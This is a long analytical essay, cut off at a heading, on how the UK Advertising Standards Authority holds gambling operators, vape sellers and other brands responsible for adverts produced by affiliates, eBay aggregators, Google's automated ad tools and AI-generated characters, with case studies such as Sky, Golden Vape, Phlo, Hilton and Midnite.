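Morten Ronde, who ran a Danish trade association for online gambling, found it "very unsatisfactory" that affiliates seemed to have no responsibility of their own. SBC News' *Sky Bet’s Affiliate Hub closure due to ‘increasingly tough enforcement stances’* (2017) quotes him as saying that the authorities went after operators "because they are easier to locate". Ronde spoke for the industry, and affiliates are also responsible under the CAP Code. But his criticism fits the September rulings well enough, since the ASA named no affiliate in any of them.

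The main reply is that only the operator chooses its affiliates, decides what to pay them and can stop paying. The sub-affiliate wrote about Gala Bingo only because somebody would pay for the customers. Paterson recalls that Sarah Harrison, then the Gambling Commission's chief executive, told operators in February 2017, a month before the first William adverts, that there was "no 'fudge'" about their responsibility for affiliates. On this view, Ladbrokes' failure to identify its affiliate counts against it, because Ladbrokes had set up a system in which somebody could advertise its casino for money without Ladbrokes knowing who it was.

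This reply is less convincing when a network is in between. Gala Bingo did not choose the sub-affiliate and TALA did not choose Sheppard, but both chose to find customers through an intermediary, and they could have asked it for more information or stopped using it. However, a small brand may lack the bargaining power to get that information from a large network.

The rule is also easier to defend because the sanction is mild. The ASA told the operators not to run the adverts again and to take more care, and it published their names. A large fine would be harder to justify for an operator that had done everything it reasonably could.

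### Sky closes its affiliate programme

Sky Betting and Gaming, the group behind Sky Vegas and Sky Bingo, closed its UK affiliate programme that autumn. SBC News' *#boscon2017* (2017) says that the William rulings led to the closure, but Sky announced it nine days before the ASA published them. Sky told its affiliates on 4 September that it would end the programme by 2 October, according to SBC News (2017).

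Richard Flint, Sky's chief executive, nevertheless called the ASA matter "really the last straw" in the decision. He may have meant the investigation rather than the ruling, since Sky Vegas had to answer the ASA's questions before the ruling came out. The Sky Bingo ruling had also appeared a month before the closure.

Sky had other reasons besides the embarrassment that the ASA's rulings could cause. Flint was also worried about its gambling licence, and Sky's notice to affiliates called managing their output "a significant risk to our business from a regulatory perspective". Flint also recalled a meeting with the Premier League about illegal streaming websites, where Sky Bet's own affiliate banners appeared on the pages under review.

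The closure hurt affiliates that had nothing to do with William. Matthew Glazier, managing director of the affiliate Bookies.com, said the closure had "decimated" some businesses. Sky gave 28 days' notice, although its contracts allowed it to give none. Jesper Soegaard, chief executive of the affiliate Better Collective, complained that Sky could have kept paying for the customers affiliates had already sent.

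Other operators kept their programmes but tightened them. Also before the four rulings, Paddy Power Betfair announced that it would suspend an affiliate after a single breach of its policies, according to CMS's *ASA rules against four gambling operators for affiliate marketing breaches*. Ladbrokes Coral said it had been cutting the number of affiliates it worked with. A group of leading affiliates reportedly set up a trade body to write a code of practice.

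Sky may not have given up on affiliates altogether. Garner counted the websites linking to Sky Bet's affiliate tracking address and found that 680 had disappeared since September 2017 and 74 new ones had appeared. The new sites tended to rank better in search results and looked less like spam. Garner took this as a sign that Sky was rebuilding with affiliates it trusted, but he could not reliably separate British affiliates from foreign ones, so the figures do not show that the UK programme had reopened.

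## Adverts generated from marketplace listings without the seller's knowledge (Golden Vape and Genie, 2025)

On 14 May 2025 the ASA ruled against two online vape shops, Golden Vape and UKVAPINGSTORE, over Google adverts that other companies had placed. The shops had only listed their products on eBay, whereas Sky Vegas and the other operators in the William case had set up affiliate programmes and paid for the customers they received. Golden Vape said it had no relationship with the company that advertised its products.

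### How an eBay listing became a Google advert

The process, as eBay explained it to the ASA (2025), works like this:

1. A shop that wants to sell on eBay accepts the User Agreement, which requires it to let third parties advertise its listings. It cannot opt out.
2. The shop lists a product.
3. One of eBay's partners uses the listing to make an advert and pays Google to display it. Nobody notifies the shop.
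4. A shopper clicks the advert and reaches a page where the product is for sale.
5. If the shopper buys it, eBay pays the partner a fee. The shopper pays no more than usual.

Such partners are called aggregators because they collect products from many sellers. The ASA did not describe how they produce their adverts, but *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* (2025), a note by the law firm RPC, describes Golden Vape's advert as auto-generated. That is plausible, since paying somebody to write an advert for a £4.50 pack of vape pods would hardly be worthwhile.

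eBay's *User Agreement* (2025), in the version that applied to existing users from 15 April 2025, mentions this advertising in one item of a long list of listing conditions. It says that eBay gives third parties access to listings, for example for price comparison sites and "third-party advertising placements". The same agreement lets sellers opt out of eBay's Global Shipping Programme and its Click & Collect service, so an opt-out for advertising seems feasible.

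### The Golden Vape ruling

The ASA identified the Golden Vape advert through its own intelligence-gathering. The advert, seen on 22 November 2024, showed a vape product with a price, an offer of free delivery and the words "Shop now". The aggregator Shoparade had placed it. The advert linked to a page selling replacement pods that contained nicotine.

Rule 22.12 of the CAP Code bans online adverts that directly or indirectly promote nicotine vapes, unless the product is licensed as a medicine. Sellers may give factual information on their own websites, and sometimes in other unpaid online space they control, because consumers have to seek it out. This exception does not cover paid Google adverts, so a picture and a price that might have been acceptable in Golden Vape's shop broke the rule once Shoparade paid to display them.

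Golden Vape told the ASA that it had never run or approved advertising through Google or any other platform. It had not known what Shoparade was doing, and when it found out, it asked Shoparade to remove any unauthorised adverts. Shoparade did not reply to the ASA.

The ASA accepted that Shoparade had made the advert without any input from Golden Vape, and welcomed the request to remove it. But it held that Golden Vape, "as the marketer", was responsible for ensuring its adverts complied. It did not explain why an advert made by Shoparade counted as Golden Vape's. In the William rulings, the ASA had pointed out that the operators benefited. Golden Vape would also have gained from any sale, but here the ASA relied only on the company's role as the marketer.

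### Who was held to what

The UKVAPINGSTORE ruling had the same outcome, although this time the aggregator, Falcon Galaxy, replied and the seller did not. Falcon Galaxy had placed an advert with offers such as "Buy 3 Get 1 FREE". The same offers appeared in the shop's listing for the pods, so Falcon Galaxy had probably copied them from there. It told the ASA (2025) that it had removed the advert from its current and future campaigns.

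Asian Trader's *Vaping firms hit by ASA ruling over third-party Google ads* describes both shops as unaware that their listings would lead to adverts elsewhere. This is less certain for UKVAPINGSTORE, which never gave its account. The ASA wrote only that the aggregator "may" have created the advert without the shop's input, and decided this would make no difference.

| | Part in the advert | Response to the ASA | Outcome |
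|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Vape | Listed the product | Denied any involvement | Responsible as marketer; told to keep such adverts out of Google and other banned media |
| Shoparade | Placed the advert | None | Same instruction; criticised for not replying |
| UKVAPINGSTORE | Listed the product | None | Responsible as marketer; same instruction; criticised for not replying |
| Falcon Galaxy | Placed the advert | Said it had removed it | Same instruction |
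| eBay | Gave partners access to the listings and paid them for sales | Explained its terms | No instruction |
| Google | Displayed the adverts | None recorded | No instruction |

The ASA also referred both cases to CAP's compliance team.

In another 2025 ruling, on Glamour Shots, the affiliate Genie said that its selection of adverts was fully automated and that no person reviewed it. This may explain how an unsuitable advert got through, but rule 1.8 makes no exception for adverts that nobody checked. Genie's position was closer to Shoparade's than to Golden Vape's. An affiliate that automates its adverts knows that they are going out unreviewed and can add a filter or a human check, whereas Golden Vape did not know that anybody was advertising its products.

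### Could the ruling change what a seller does?

Golden Vape was told to make sure that adverts of this kind did not appear on Google. It asked Shoparade to stop, but any of eBay's other partners could advertise the same pods the next day. Golden Vape had no contract with these partners and would not hear about the advert. The only certain way to comply was to stop listing nicotine vapes on eBay.

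RPC advises businesses to put advertising rules into their agreements with affiliates and marketplaces, and to use AI to look for unauthorised adverts. The advice on contracts suits a company that negotiates its agreements, as a casino does with its affiliates. It is little use to a small shop on eBay's standard terms, which Osborne Clarke's *Vape escape ASA cracks down on vape ads* (2025) notes were not open to negotiation. Searching for adverts is more realistic, but a shop that searches Google for its own products will see only some of the adverts shown to other people, and only after the breach has happened.

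Other vape sellers had more control because they invited affiliates to promote their vapes and could withdraw the invitation. Marketing Beat's *ASA clamps down on vape firms for affiliate marketing schemes* (2024) reports on earlier action against companies that ran their own affiliate schemes, and includes a picture of the JAC Vapour web page where affiliates could sign up.

In a later case, in February 2026, the ASA (2026) upheld a complaint from the UK Vaping Industry Association about seven of Golden Vape's eBay listings. Some included text generated by eBay's software, such as "BUY 7, GET 4 FREE". The ASA held Golden Vape responsible for this text because eBay had generated it from settings Golden Vape had chosen. Golden Vape was better able to act on this ruling because it could change those settings, and it said it had already removed the promotional elements from its listings. The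 same reasoning would apply to a seller that asks an AI tool for a discount banner, since the seller chooses what to ask for and can check the result.

The February ruling also makes the 2025 rulings harder to follow. The ASA decided that factual vape listings were acceptable on eBay because Golden Vape's shop and listings "could only be found by those actively seeking" them. But nine months earlier it had ruled that eBay's partners were paying Google to advertise such listings. eBay may have stopped this before the Golden Vape ruling, but the ASA did not say so. If the practice continued, a vape shop could follow the ASA's guidance on listings exactly and still be responsible for a banned advert.

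### The case for holding the seller responsible

As with gambling operators, the best argument for the rule is that it gives the regulator somebody it can reach. Only the seller answered the ASA in the Golden Vape case, and only the aggregator did in the other. If the ASA could have pursued only the company that made the advert, it would have got no reply in the Golden Vape case.

A rule that excused sellers who did not know about an advert would reward them for not finding out. A shop could list vapes wherever other companies were likely to advertise them, take the extra sales and truthfully say that it had not arranged the adverts. The seller also knows that it is selling vapes and that the law restricts how it can advertise them, while an aggregator's software may treat them like any other item.

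The sanction was also as mild as in the William rulings, and the ASA published Golden Vape's denial with its decision. On this view, being responsible means having to help correct the advert, which Golden Vape had already tried to do.

### The case against

The criticism is that the ASA demanded more than help with correcting an advert. It told Golden Vape to ensure a result that depended on eBay and on companies Golden Vape had never dealt with. Osborne Clarke calls this a "high burden" for sellers of regulated products. A strict rule can be reasonable when the business can reduce the risk by taking more care, as an operator can by vetting its affiliates. But Golden Vape could have reduced the risk very little without giving up a sales channel that the ASA now accepts for factual listings.

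The ASA was also stricter than the law that rule 22.12 reflects. Under regulation 43 of *The Tobacco and Related Products Regulations 2016*, a business must not include a vape advert in an online service or "procure the inclusion" of one. A prosecutor would have to show that Golden Vape had procured Shoparade's advert by agreeing to eBay's terms, which would be difficult. Even then, Golden Vape would have a defence if it had used all due diligence to avoid the offence. The difference is partly justified, because a conviction is much more serious than an ASA ruling. But it means a seller can break the Code through an advert that no court would convict it for.

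The criticism seems stronger to me than the defence only on the instruction. It was reasonable to ask Golden Vape for an explanation and help removing the advert, but less reasonable to hold it responsible for every future advert that eBay's partners might place.

### Was eBay better placed to prevent the breach?

eBay could have prevented both adverts by keeping nicotine vapes out of the listings it let partners advertise in the UK. It had the means to identify them. eBay includes electronic cigarettes among the products that sellers may need its approval to list, and its *User Agreement* describes algorithms, including AI, that check the words and images in new listings for illegal items. One change by eBay would have protected every vape shop on the site, whereas each shop would have to search for adverts separately.

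eBay also had a hold over the partners because it paid them. The ASA did not name the scheme through which they earned their fees, but it resembles eBay's affiliate programme. In the standard contract of the eBay Partner Network (2024), affiliates need written approval before they create their own promotional material. The network can audit them, order them to stop a promotion immediately, withhold their commission and expel them. The contract even calls eBay the "Advertiser". It requires affiliates to cover losses that their adverts cause to the network or to eBay companies, but gives sellers no such protection.

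eBay has since tightened its control over how affiliates use AI. Morton, in *eBay Tightens Affiliate Rules*, reports that from January 2026 affiliates need written approval before they put eBay's data into a generative AI service. The new terms are meant to protect the data, not to keep adverts within the rules, but they show how much eBay can demand of affiliates when it wants to.

In eBay's defence, it was not selling the vapes, its listings fall under many different advertising rules, and it could not reasonably be expected to know whether every claim in them was true. But the ban on vape adverts depends mainly on what the product is and where the advert appears, and eBay could check what a product is more easily than whether a claim about a face cream is true. The ASA arguably had grounds to address eBay as well, as one of the "other service suppliers" in rule 1.8, and it did not explain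 why it gave eBay no instruction.

Parliament has since gone further than the ASA did. The *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* makes it an offence for a business to cause the publication of a vape advert if it knows, or has reason to suspect, it is doing so. A separate offence covers companies whose internet services publish or distribute the advert, including those that learn of it and fail to take all reasonable steps to stop people seeing it. These provisions are not yet in force. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ending the advertising and sponsorship of vaping and nicotine products* (2026), the government intends the ban to start on 1 June 2027 and is working with CAP to update the Code.

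The Act protects companies that only store what their users upload, if they did not know about the advert and remove it promptly once they learn of it. eBay might struggle to rely on this protection if it were still giving vape listings to partners and paying them for the sales, because it has had reason to suspect what those partners might do with the listings since the ASA asked about them. A seller in Golden Vape's position would have a better defence the first time, but after an ASA ruling it could no longer say it had no reason to suspect.

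## Adverts assembled by Google's automated tools (Stripe and Stare, Phlo, Superdry and Hilton, 2023 to 2025)

Stripe & Stare, Phlo, Superdry and Hilton all chose to advertise on Google, unlike Golden Vape. Each used a Google product that automated some of the decisions about its advert. The ASA ruled against all four.

### How the products put an advert together

Performance Max runs a single campaign across Google's search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as online sales, and usually uploads headlines, descriptions, images and videos. According to *About Performance Max campaigns*, Google's AI then finds an audience, sets the bids and shows the advert it expects to work best. Google's *Build an asset group* explains that the software can combine any item with any other in the same group. Ten headlines, four descriptions and ten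 images would make 400 different adverts if each advert used one of each. Somebody could approve all 24 items without foreseeing that "Half price today" would appear above a coat that isn't in the sale.

Performance Max can also write advert text. Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* describes a setting, on by default, that produces headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web pages, partly with generative AI. Google refreshes this text at least every 48 hours. According to the trade site Search Engine Land, the software can also take images from the website if the advertiser allows it.

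Dynamic Search Ads are narrower, in that the advertiser writes a description and Google writes the headline from the website and the customer's search. Google's *About Dynamic Search Ads* gives the example of someone who searches for "luxury hotel New York" and sees the headline "Luxury hotel - NYC". Google cannot guarantee which headline will appear, but tells advertisers that they are responsible for the final text.

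The third product, Travel Feeds in Search Ads, adds hotel prices to search adverts. A hotel company or booking site sends Google a continuously updated feed of its prices, and Google chooses what to show and in what format.

| | What the software decides | What the advertiser can see | What the advertiser can switch off or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Max | Audience, bid, placement and combination of items; sometimes the text, images or video | Possible combinations in a preview; a report that marks the text Google created | Generated text, single items, web pages, some kinds of surrounding content |
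| Dynamic Search Ads | The headline and the page it leads to | Searches that triggered the adverts; not the headline in advance | Web pages and search terms |
| Travel Feeds in Search Ads | The price and the format | The prices it sends to Google; reports on the format | The feed, for one campaign or the whole account |

These are the controls in Google's current help pages. Advertisers may have had fewer when the adverts below appeared.

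### An unsuitable image

In March 2023 the ASA ruled on a advert for the clothing brand Stripe & Stare. The advert had appeared on a gaming website and showed a model with an unbuttoned top. A member of the public had complained that the image sexualised the model. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Google's Performance Max had automatically selected the image from the inner pages of the company's website.

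The ASA agreed with the complaint. In its later guidance on AI and deepfakes, it explains that the image presented the woman as a stereotypical sexual object, which the product did not require, and that poor targeting made the advert worse. The ASA held Stripe & Stare primarily responsible even though Google's tools had produced the advert.

Stripe & Stare had put the picture on its own website for people shopping for clothes, and the software placed it on a games site. The company had some control over both the picture and where it appeared, because it could have kept the picture away from the software or restricted where its adverts ran, but it would have had to think of this beforehand. Google has since started showing advertisers examples of the adverts it might make from their web pages before a campaign goes live, which makes an unsuitable picture easier to spot.

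### A headline for prescription medicines

Phlo runs an online clinic whose treatments include prescription-only medicines. On 2 December 2024 the ASA saw a Google search advert for the clinic with the words "Weight loss Injections". Rule 12.12 of the CAP Code bans advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. The advert named no product, but the ASA, which had taken advice from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, reasoned that every weight-loss injection is a prescription-only medicine, so the phrase alone broke the rule.

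Phlo believed that its marketing followed the regulators' guidelines, but accepted that people could have taken the phrase as promoting medicines. It said the phrase had appeared inadvertently because Dynamic Search Ads had generated the headline and description from the user's search. Google replied that the headlines came from the advertiser's website and that advertisers chose whether to use the product. Phlo said it had withdrawn the advert before the ASA's investigation began, while Google said the advert came down after Google learned of the investigation.

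The ASA settled neither point. It found a breach, welcomed Phlo's tighter review process and told Phlo, but not Google, to avoid promoting such medicines in future. Lewis Silkin writes that the ASA emphasised in this case that automated formats are no excuse. This fairly describes the result, but the ASA's published reasoning does not mention automation.

A person checking the headline might also have let it through, because Phlo's advert appeared months before the ASA's 2025 rulings on weight-loss medicines. According to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, those rulings established that phrases such as "weight-loss injections" can count as references to prescription-only medicines.

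The gambling operator Lottoland gave a similar explanation for an advert on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It said that a default setting had assembled random words from online sources and left out those that would have made clear that customers were betting. According to iGB Affiliate's *ASA raps Lottoland over misleading search engine adverts*, Lottoland also said that Bing had confirmed the setting was no longer active in the UK. Bing could remove the risk for every UK advertiser that had left the setting on, whereas Phlo could change only its own campaigns.

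### Who wrote "Sustainable Style"?

On 3 December 2025 the ASA (2025) ruled against a Google advert for the clothing retailer Superdry. It read "Superdry: Sustainable Style. Unlock a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". Under the CAP Code, an advertiser must make the basis of an environmental claim clear and hold strong evidence for any absolute claim. The ASA thought consumers would take the advert to mean Superdry's whole range did no harm to the environment, from production to disposal.

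Superdry replied that it had meant only that shoppers could put together a wardrobe from products with sustainable attributes. Its figures showed that 64% of the items it bought contained some sustainably sourced material. The ASA did not accept this as evidence for the much broader claim.

Superdry's advert ran in a Performance Max campaign, but the ASA did not record who wrote the disputed words. Superdry mentioned the automation only to explain that different searches led shoppers to different pages of its website, and never told the ASA that Google had written the text. It also defended the advert's "purpose", which suggests that a person chose the words, although it later said that the advert had been "produced in error". Google's software can write headlines of this kind, so it may have written this green claim, but the ruling is not evidence that it did.

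The ASA did not discuss automation in its reasoning here either. Using "sustainable" without explanation was enough for a breach, whether a person or a tool had written it. On the same day, according to Lewis Silkin, the ASA ruled against search adverts by Nike and Lacoste that also used the word without explanation.

However, the way Performance Max chose the landing page weakened Superdry's defence. Superdry pointed out that its product pages gave details such as "100% organic cotton", but an advertiser that lets Google choose the page can't be sure that a particular shopper will reach the right explanation. It is safer to put the explanation in the advert or drop the claim.

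### Hotel prices without dates

In April 2025 the ASA saw two Hilton adverts on Google, one offering rooms at a hotel in Hamilton "From £68" and the other rooms in Newcastle "From £59". Neither gave a date. Hilton told the ASA it was testing Travel Feeds in Search Ads and believed a technical error had replaced the date with another character. It also supplied screenshots to show that customers could have booked at those prices.

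The ASA said it had to judge the advert as consumers would have seen it. Because the advert gave no date, they would expect a significant proportion of rooms to be available at the price across a range of dates, and Hilton could not say how many had been available at that price. The ASA accepted that Hilton could not choose the price or the format, but using the feature was optional, so Hilton remained responsible for the result.

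Two related rulings cast some doubt on the idea of a malfunction. Travelodge's adverts, seen a month later, also lacked dates, but Travelodge did not call this an error. It told the ASA it would ask Google to start showing dates. Booking.com also advertised an undated price, and told the ASA it had no control over which price Google displayed. The format may often have left out the date, although the ASA did not investigate this.

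Travelodge's case also shows that using software to check advertised prices against the hotel's booking system would not have been enough. Its Nottingham advert offered rooms from £25, and over 71% of the available rooms did cost £25 on 18 May. The advert was still misleading because the offer applied only to that night.

The feature was optional only in that advertisers could opt out. Google's *Improve ad performance with Travel Feeds in Search Ads* explains that campaigns with a linked travel feed include the feed's information automatically. Hilton knew it was testing the feature, but another hotel company might not have noticed that Google had added prices to its adverts.

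The ASA's reasoning is still more persuasive for Hilton, which could have switched the feature off and carried on advertising, than for Golden Vape, which had no such option. An advertiser's choice to use a tool therefore helps to justify holding the advertiser responsible, but the ASA does not require such a choice.

### How to check adverts that nobody can read in full

In its guidance, the ASA tells advertisers to "sense-check" what AI tools produce for misleading content and harmful stereotypes, and to consider whether the advert suits its audience and placement. It also warns that a convincing fake celebrity endorsement will probably break the Code. The guidance makes no exception for campaigns with too many versions to read, and gives no method for checking them.

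The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) is more specific. The association represents advertisers, agencies and media companies, and it developed the voluntary guide with the ASA and the government. The guide matches the amount of checking to the potential harm:

| Risk | Examples | Suggested checks before publication | Suggested checks afterwards |
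|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gambling, finance and healthcare; claims about health, safety or what a product can do | Several stages of expert review; senior approval | Real-time monitoring with automated alerts |
| Medium | A real person's likeness, used with permission and disclosed | Review by one expert; a manager's approval | Weekly or monthly audits |
| Low | General creative content | Automated screening | Spot checks and quarterly reviews |

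These checks are difficult to apply to a headline that the software assembles only when somebody searches. Phlo's advert would fall into the high-risk group, but no expert could have reviewed the exact headline in advance. To follow the guide, a clinic or casino would have to give the software only text that experts had already approved, or review every web page the software could draw on. The Advertising Association also advises against using AI systems that cannot reliably avoid harmful outputs.

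Superdry's advert doesn't fit neatly into any of the examples, and a marketing department could easily have placed it in the low-risk group as general creative content. Automated screening might then have been the only check before publication, and it would have caught the advert only if somebody had set the software to look for unexplained environmental claims.

Google lets advertisers set some limits of this kind in Performance Max. They can ban up to 25 words or phrases from the generated text and add up to 40 broader instructions per campaign, according to Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)*. Banning "injections" would not block "jabs". An instruction never to mention prescription medicines would cover more, but the advertiser would rely on the software to interpret it correctly, and Google describes the feature as experimental.

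One of Google's sample instructions is to include "T&C apply" in any advert that promotes a discount. For a casino bonus, those words alone would not satisfy the Gambling Commission if the advert had room for any of the significant conditions.

Advertisers can also turn off generated text altogether, but Google may still adjust the titles of product adverts to match a search. The software also still makes its own videos if the advertiser uploads none, according to Google's *Controlling text customization in Performance Max campaigns*.

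Lewis Silkin recommends restricting automated campaigns to wording that has already been cleared. That seems the most reliable approach for regulated products, although it gives up much of the software's benefit and needs repeating when the software changes. Ervin (2026), in *We’re upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max*, announces that Google will start moving Dynamic Search Ads campaigns to a newer system automatically in February 2027. The new system draws on more than the advertiser's website, and Google will switch on its text generation during the move. Advertisers will keep their existing limits on web pages and can add banned words, but a company that checked its settings in 2026 will need to check them again.

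### How the ASA finds these adverts

The Stripe & Stare case began with a complaint. The ASA found the Phlo, Superdry and Hilton adverts itself, using its Active Ad Monitoring system, which scanned nearly 60 million online adverts in 2025. According to the ASA and CAP, the system captures adverts and uses AI to flag those that may break the rules. Human experts review these and decide whether to act, and the ASA uses what they learn to improve the system.

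The system contributed to 36 projects in 2025. Advertisers amended or withdrew 22,383 adverts that year as a result of the ASA's work, but this figure also includes cases that began with complaints. The ASA now uses 45% of its regulatory resources to look for problems itself, up from 5% in 2012.

In one trial, the ASA used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check nearly 6,000 alcohol-related adverts against all the alcohol rules. About 96% appeared to comply, but 48% of the adverts for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, such as not clearly stating the alcohol content.

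The ASA can scan only the versions of an advert that its system captures, so it may miss a headline that Google writes for an unusual search. But one captured version is enough for a ruling, as in Phlo's case, and the advertiser has to make sure that every version complies. ASA and CAP plan a study of gambling adverts similar to the alcohol trial, so a gambling operator that uses these tools may first hear of a bad advert from the ASA, even if no customer has complained and none of its staff have seen it.

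## A betting firm's AI-generated characters, one made in-house and one by an affiliate (Midnite, 2025 and 2026)

Two adverts for the betting app Midnite featured AI-generated people. Midnite itself posted the first, a parody of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold, in May 2025. In the summer of 2026, an affiliate made the second, which showed a man who did not exist. The ASA found that both adverts broke the CAP Code, and each time it addressed its instruction to Dribble Media Ltd, which trades as Midnite.

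### A footballer's farewell speech

On 25 May 2025, when Alexander-Arnold was leaving Liverpool for Real Madrid, Midnite posted a video on X that showed him giving a farewell speech to the Liverpool players. Text on the video read "ai-generated parody", and Midnite replied to its own post to say that the voices and likenesses were fictional and that no real player had endorsed it. The reply also included an over-18s notice and a safer-gambling message.

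Two people complained to the ASA, one of them a researcher at the University of Bristol. Since October 2022, rule 16.3.12 of the CAP Code has barred gambling adverts from including a person or character with strong appeal to under-18s. CAP's guidance classes footballers at top UK clubs as high-risk because so many children play football and follow professional players. Midnite agreed that Alexander-Arnold was high-risk but argued that the post was editorial content, which the Code does not cover.

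Mason and Taylor (2025), in *ASA monthly insights September 2025*, point out that the ASA had to settle this before considering whether the post broke a rule. Midnite said the post was topical football humour and contained no odds, offers or links to its website. It also said that the logo had appeared by default and that it had added the age notice and safer-gambling message voluntarily.

The Code covers unpaid posts on a company's own account if they are directly connected with the supply of goods or services. The ASA decided that this video was, because Midnite takes bets on football, posted the video during the transfer, and showed its logo throughout. The ASA thought the purpose was to promote the brand through a viral video. It also took the safer-gambling message and the logo together as a direct reference to gambling.

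The ASA's use of the safer-gambling message is the most awkward part of the ruling. Midnite had warned that operators would be less willing to include such messages if they could turn a post into an advert. The ASA's reasoning does give operators a reason to leave the message out, though probably a small one, because they would still have to explain the logo, the timing and the commercial purpose. The law firm Wiggin says in *Your ‘editorial’ content may well be an ‘advert’* that the boundary between editorial and advertising is unclear, which gives the ASA wide scope to decide. Wiggin expects even memes and comments on current events to count as promotion when a brand makes them and is clearly associated with them.

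The parody label did not help Midnite either. It made viewers less likely to think Alexander-Arnold had given the speech or endorsed a betting app, but the complaint was about his appeal to children. A parody also works only if people recognise its subject, and the ASA thought consumers would clearly recognise Alexander-Arnold. Browne Jacobson's *Star players, big stakes* explains that the rule covers characters as well as people, so it made no difference that the figure on screen was not the player himself.

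Midnite could have used the footballer's likeness if it had kept the video away from children. The ASA accepts such adverts where the audience's ages have been robustly verified. X did not let users registered as under 18 follow gambling operators or recommend the operators' posts to them, but at the time it relied on users to give their own ages. The ASA cited a 2022 survey for Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which 32% of 8- to 17-year-olds on social media had at least one account with a registered age of 18 or over.

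Two days before the parody, Midnite had posted real footage of the footballer Son Heung-Min holding the Europa League trophy, with a caption about winning £8.10 from a 30p bet. Midnite again argued that the post was editorial, and the ASA again rejected the argument. The Son post was arguably easier to classify as an advert because its caption mentioned a bet. The ASA reached the same conclusion about strong appeal to under-18s for the real footage as for the AI likeness.

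### The man with no age

The second advert, made by the affiliate Limay Media, was a paid TikTok post seen on 3 July 2026, during the football World Cup. It showed a young-looking man using a gambling app on his phone while viewers heard an offer of £30 in free bets for a £10 stake. The ASA published its ruling on 16 September.

Midnite told the ASA that it had not approved the advert or contracted Limay to publish paid social media posts for it, according to *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Midnite Affiliate's TikTok Ad* (Mullan, 2026). It said it had since ended Limay's contract and would remind its other affiliates of their obligations under the Code.

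Limay said a manager and the client normally had to approve its gambling adverts before publication. This time somebody had skipped that step, which Limay called "an isolated human error". A manager spotted the advert, and Limay removed it within a few hours.

These explanations don't fit together well. If Limay had no permission to publish paid posts, a manager's signature would not have given it permission. If it normally sent such adverts to Midnite for approval, we might expect Midnite to have known that Limay made them. Limay may, however, have been describing its procedure for clients in general. The inconsistency hardly mattered for the ASA's purposes, since neither company suggested that anyone at Midnite had approved the advert.

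Limay also defended the character by saying that he was entirely AI-generated, without any real person's image or footage, and that it had intended him to be an adult. Tupikova (2026), in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*, reports the argument more bluntly, saying that the man had no age because he was not real. These two arguments conflict, because a character with no age can't be an adult.

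The ASA judged the character's age by what viewers would see. It said that his "youthful facial features, smooth skin and a boyish hairstyle", "casual and youthful presentation" and excited manner together suggested somebody in his late teens or early twenties. It also said it had seen no evidence that the prompt asked for a person aged 25 or over. The ASA found that the advert broke rule 16.3.14, which bars gambling adverts from showing anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25 gambling or playing a significant role.

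### How the age rule applies to somebody who was never born

An ad breaks the age rule if it breaches either of the rule's two parts. The first covers people who are under 25. In July 2023 the betting-offers site freebetsdotcom posted an Instagram picture of the footballer Mason Mount, who was 24. The ASA ruled against XLMedia, the company responsible, according to CMS Law-Now's *The ASA rules that freebetsdotcom Instagram post is socially irresponsible* (2023). The site did not itself offer gambling, so the ASA applied the substance of the age rule through the Code's general requirement of social responsibility. Mount's age was public, and the complaint did not depend on how old he looked.

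The second half of the rule covers people who look under 25, whatever their age. On this wording, a 30-year-old actor who could pass for 20 should not appear in a gambling advert, even if the advertiser can prove his age. Limay's argument therefore applied only to the first half of the rule, because an invented man can look under 25 even though he cannot be under 25.

The second half of the rule also excludes people who merely look young, which suggests that CAP is concerned about the effect on the audience. A rule meant only to keep young models out of gambling work could have relied on their real ages. A teenager who sees someone apparently his own age enjoying a bet may be influenced in the same way whether or not that person exists.

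The ASA's reading of the age rule as covering generated figures is the better one, because otherwise an advertiser could avoid the rule by replacing a young actor with a convincing imitation of one. It is also consistent with an earlier ruling against Polyverse Inc over AI-generated images, which Lewis Silkin cites. Limay did have an argument from the wording, though. The strong-appeal rule mentions characters, but Evans (2026), in *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*, and CMS Law-Now describe the age rule as referring to "anyone" or "no one", which could be read literally as excluding generated figures.

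### How strong appeal applies to invented characters

An AI copy of a famous person shares that person's appeal. The ASA could therefore use what it knew about Alexander-Arnold's career and following, but a newly invented character has no career or following to consider.

The difference is clear from the ASA's ruling on another Midnite advert, in which it did not uphold the complaint. In January 2026 a 13-year-old boy saw a TikTok post in which the influencer Mia Mon played games on Midnite during an evening at home, and his parent complained. Under CAP's guidance, the ASA had to consider what Mon was known for elsewhere and how she looked and behaved in the advert.

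Midnite supplied a good deal of evidence about Mon, who was 27, posted mostly about travel, food and everyday life, and had worked with brands such as San Miguel. About 92% of the viewers of a YouTube show she co-hosted were adults. She had roughly 56,600 followers registered as under 18 on TikTok and Instagram, and the ASA estimated another 4,400 on the streaming site Twitch. The total of about 61,000 was well below the 100,000 that CAP's guidance treats as a sign of strong appeal to under-18s.

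These figures rely on the ages users gave at sign-up, which the ASA had found unreliable on X in the Alexander-Arnold case. CAP's threshold also uses registered ages, so the figures could fairly be compared with it, but Mon probably had more child followers than they show.

When a character has no followers, as with Limay's man, the advert itself is the only evidence of whether the character appeals strongly to under-18s. CMS's *Same rule, different outcome* quotes CAP's guidance on what to avoid, including child-oriented cartoon styles, princesses with exaggerated features and figures such as the Easter Bunny. It also reports that the ASA found three pieces of imagery from the games company Play'n GO likely to appeal strongly to under-18s.

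The ASA cleared a cartoon figure in a post by the bingo company Buzz Group, according to Osborne Clarke. The figure was an adult in a simple shirt, without exaggerated features, and was not a well-known character. The overall style was realistic. Realism can therefore help an advertiser under the strong-appeal rule, but not under the age rule. Limay's man would probably have passed the strong-appeal test too, since he looked like an ordinary person in casual clothes, but he looked too young to be gambling in an advert.

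An AI character with its own social media account would have no date of birth, but it could have followers. The advertiser could presumably submit those followers' ages, as Midnite did for Mon.

### What could replace a birth certificate?

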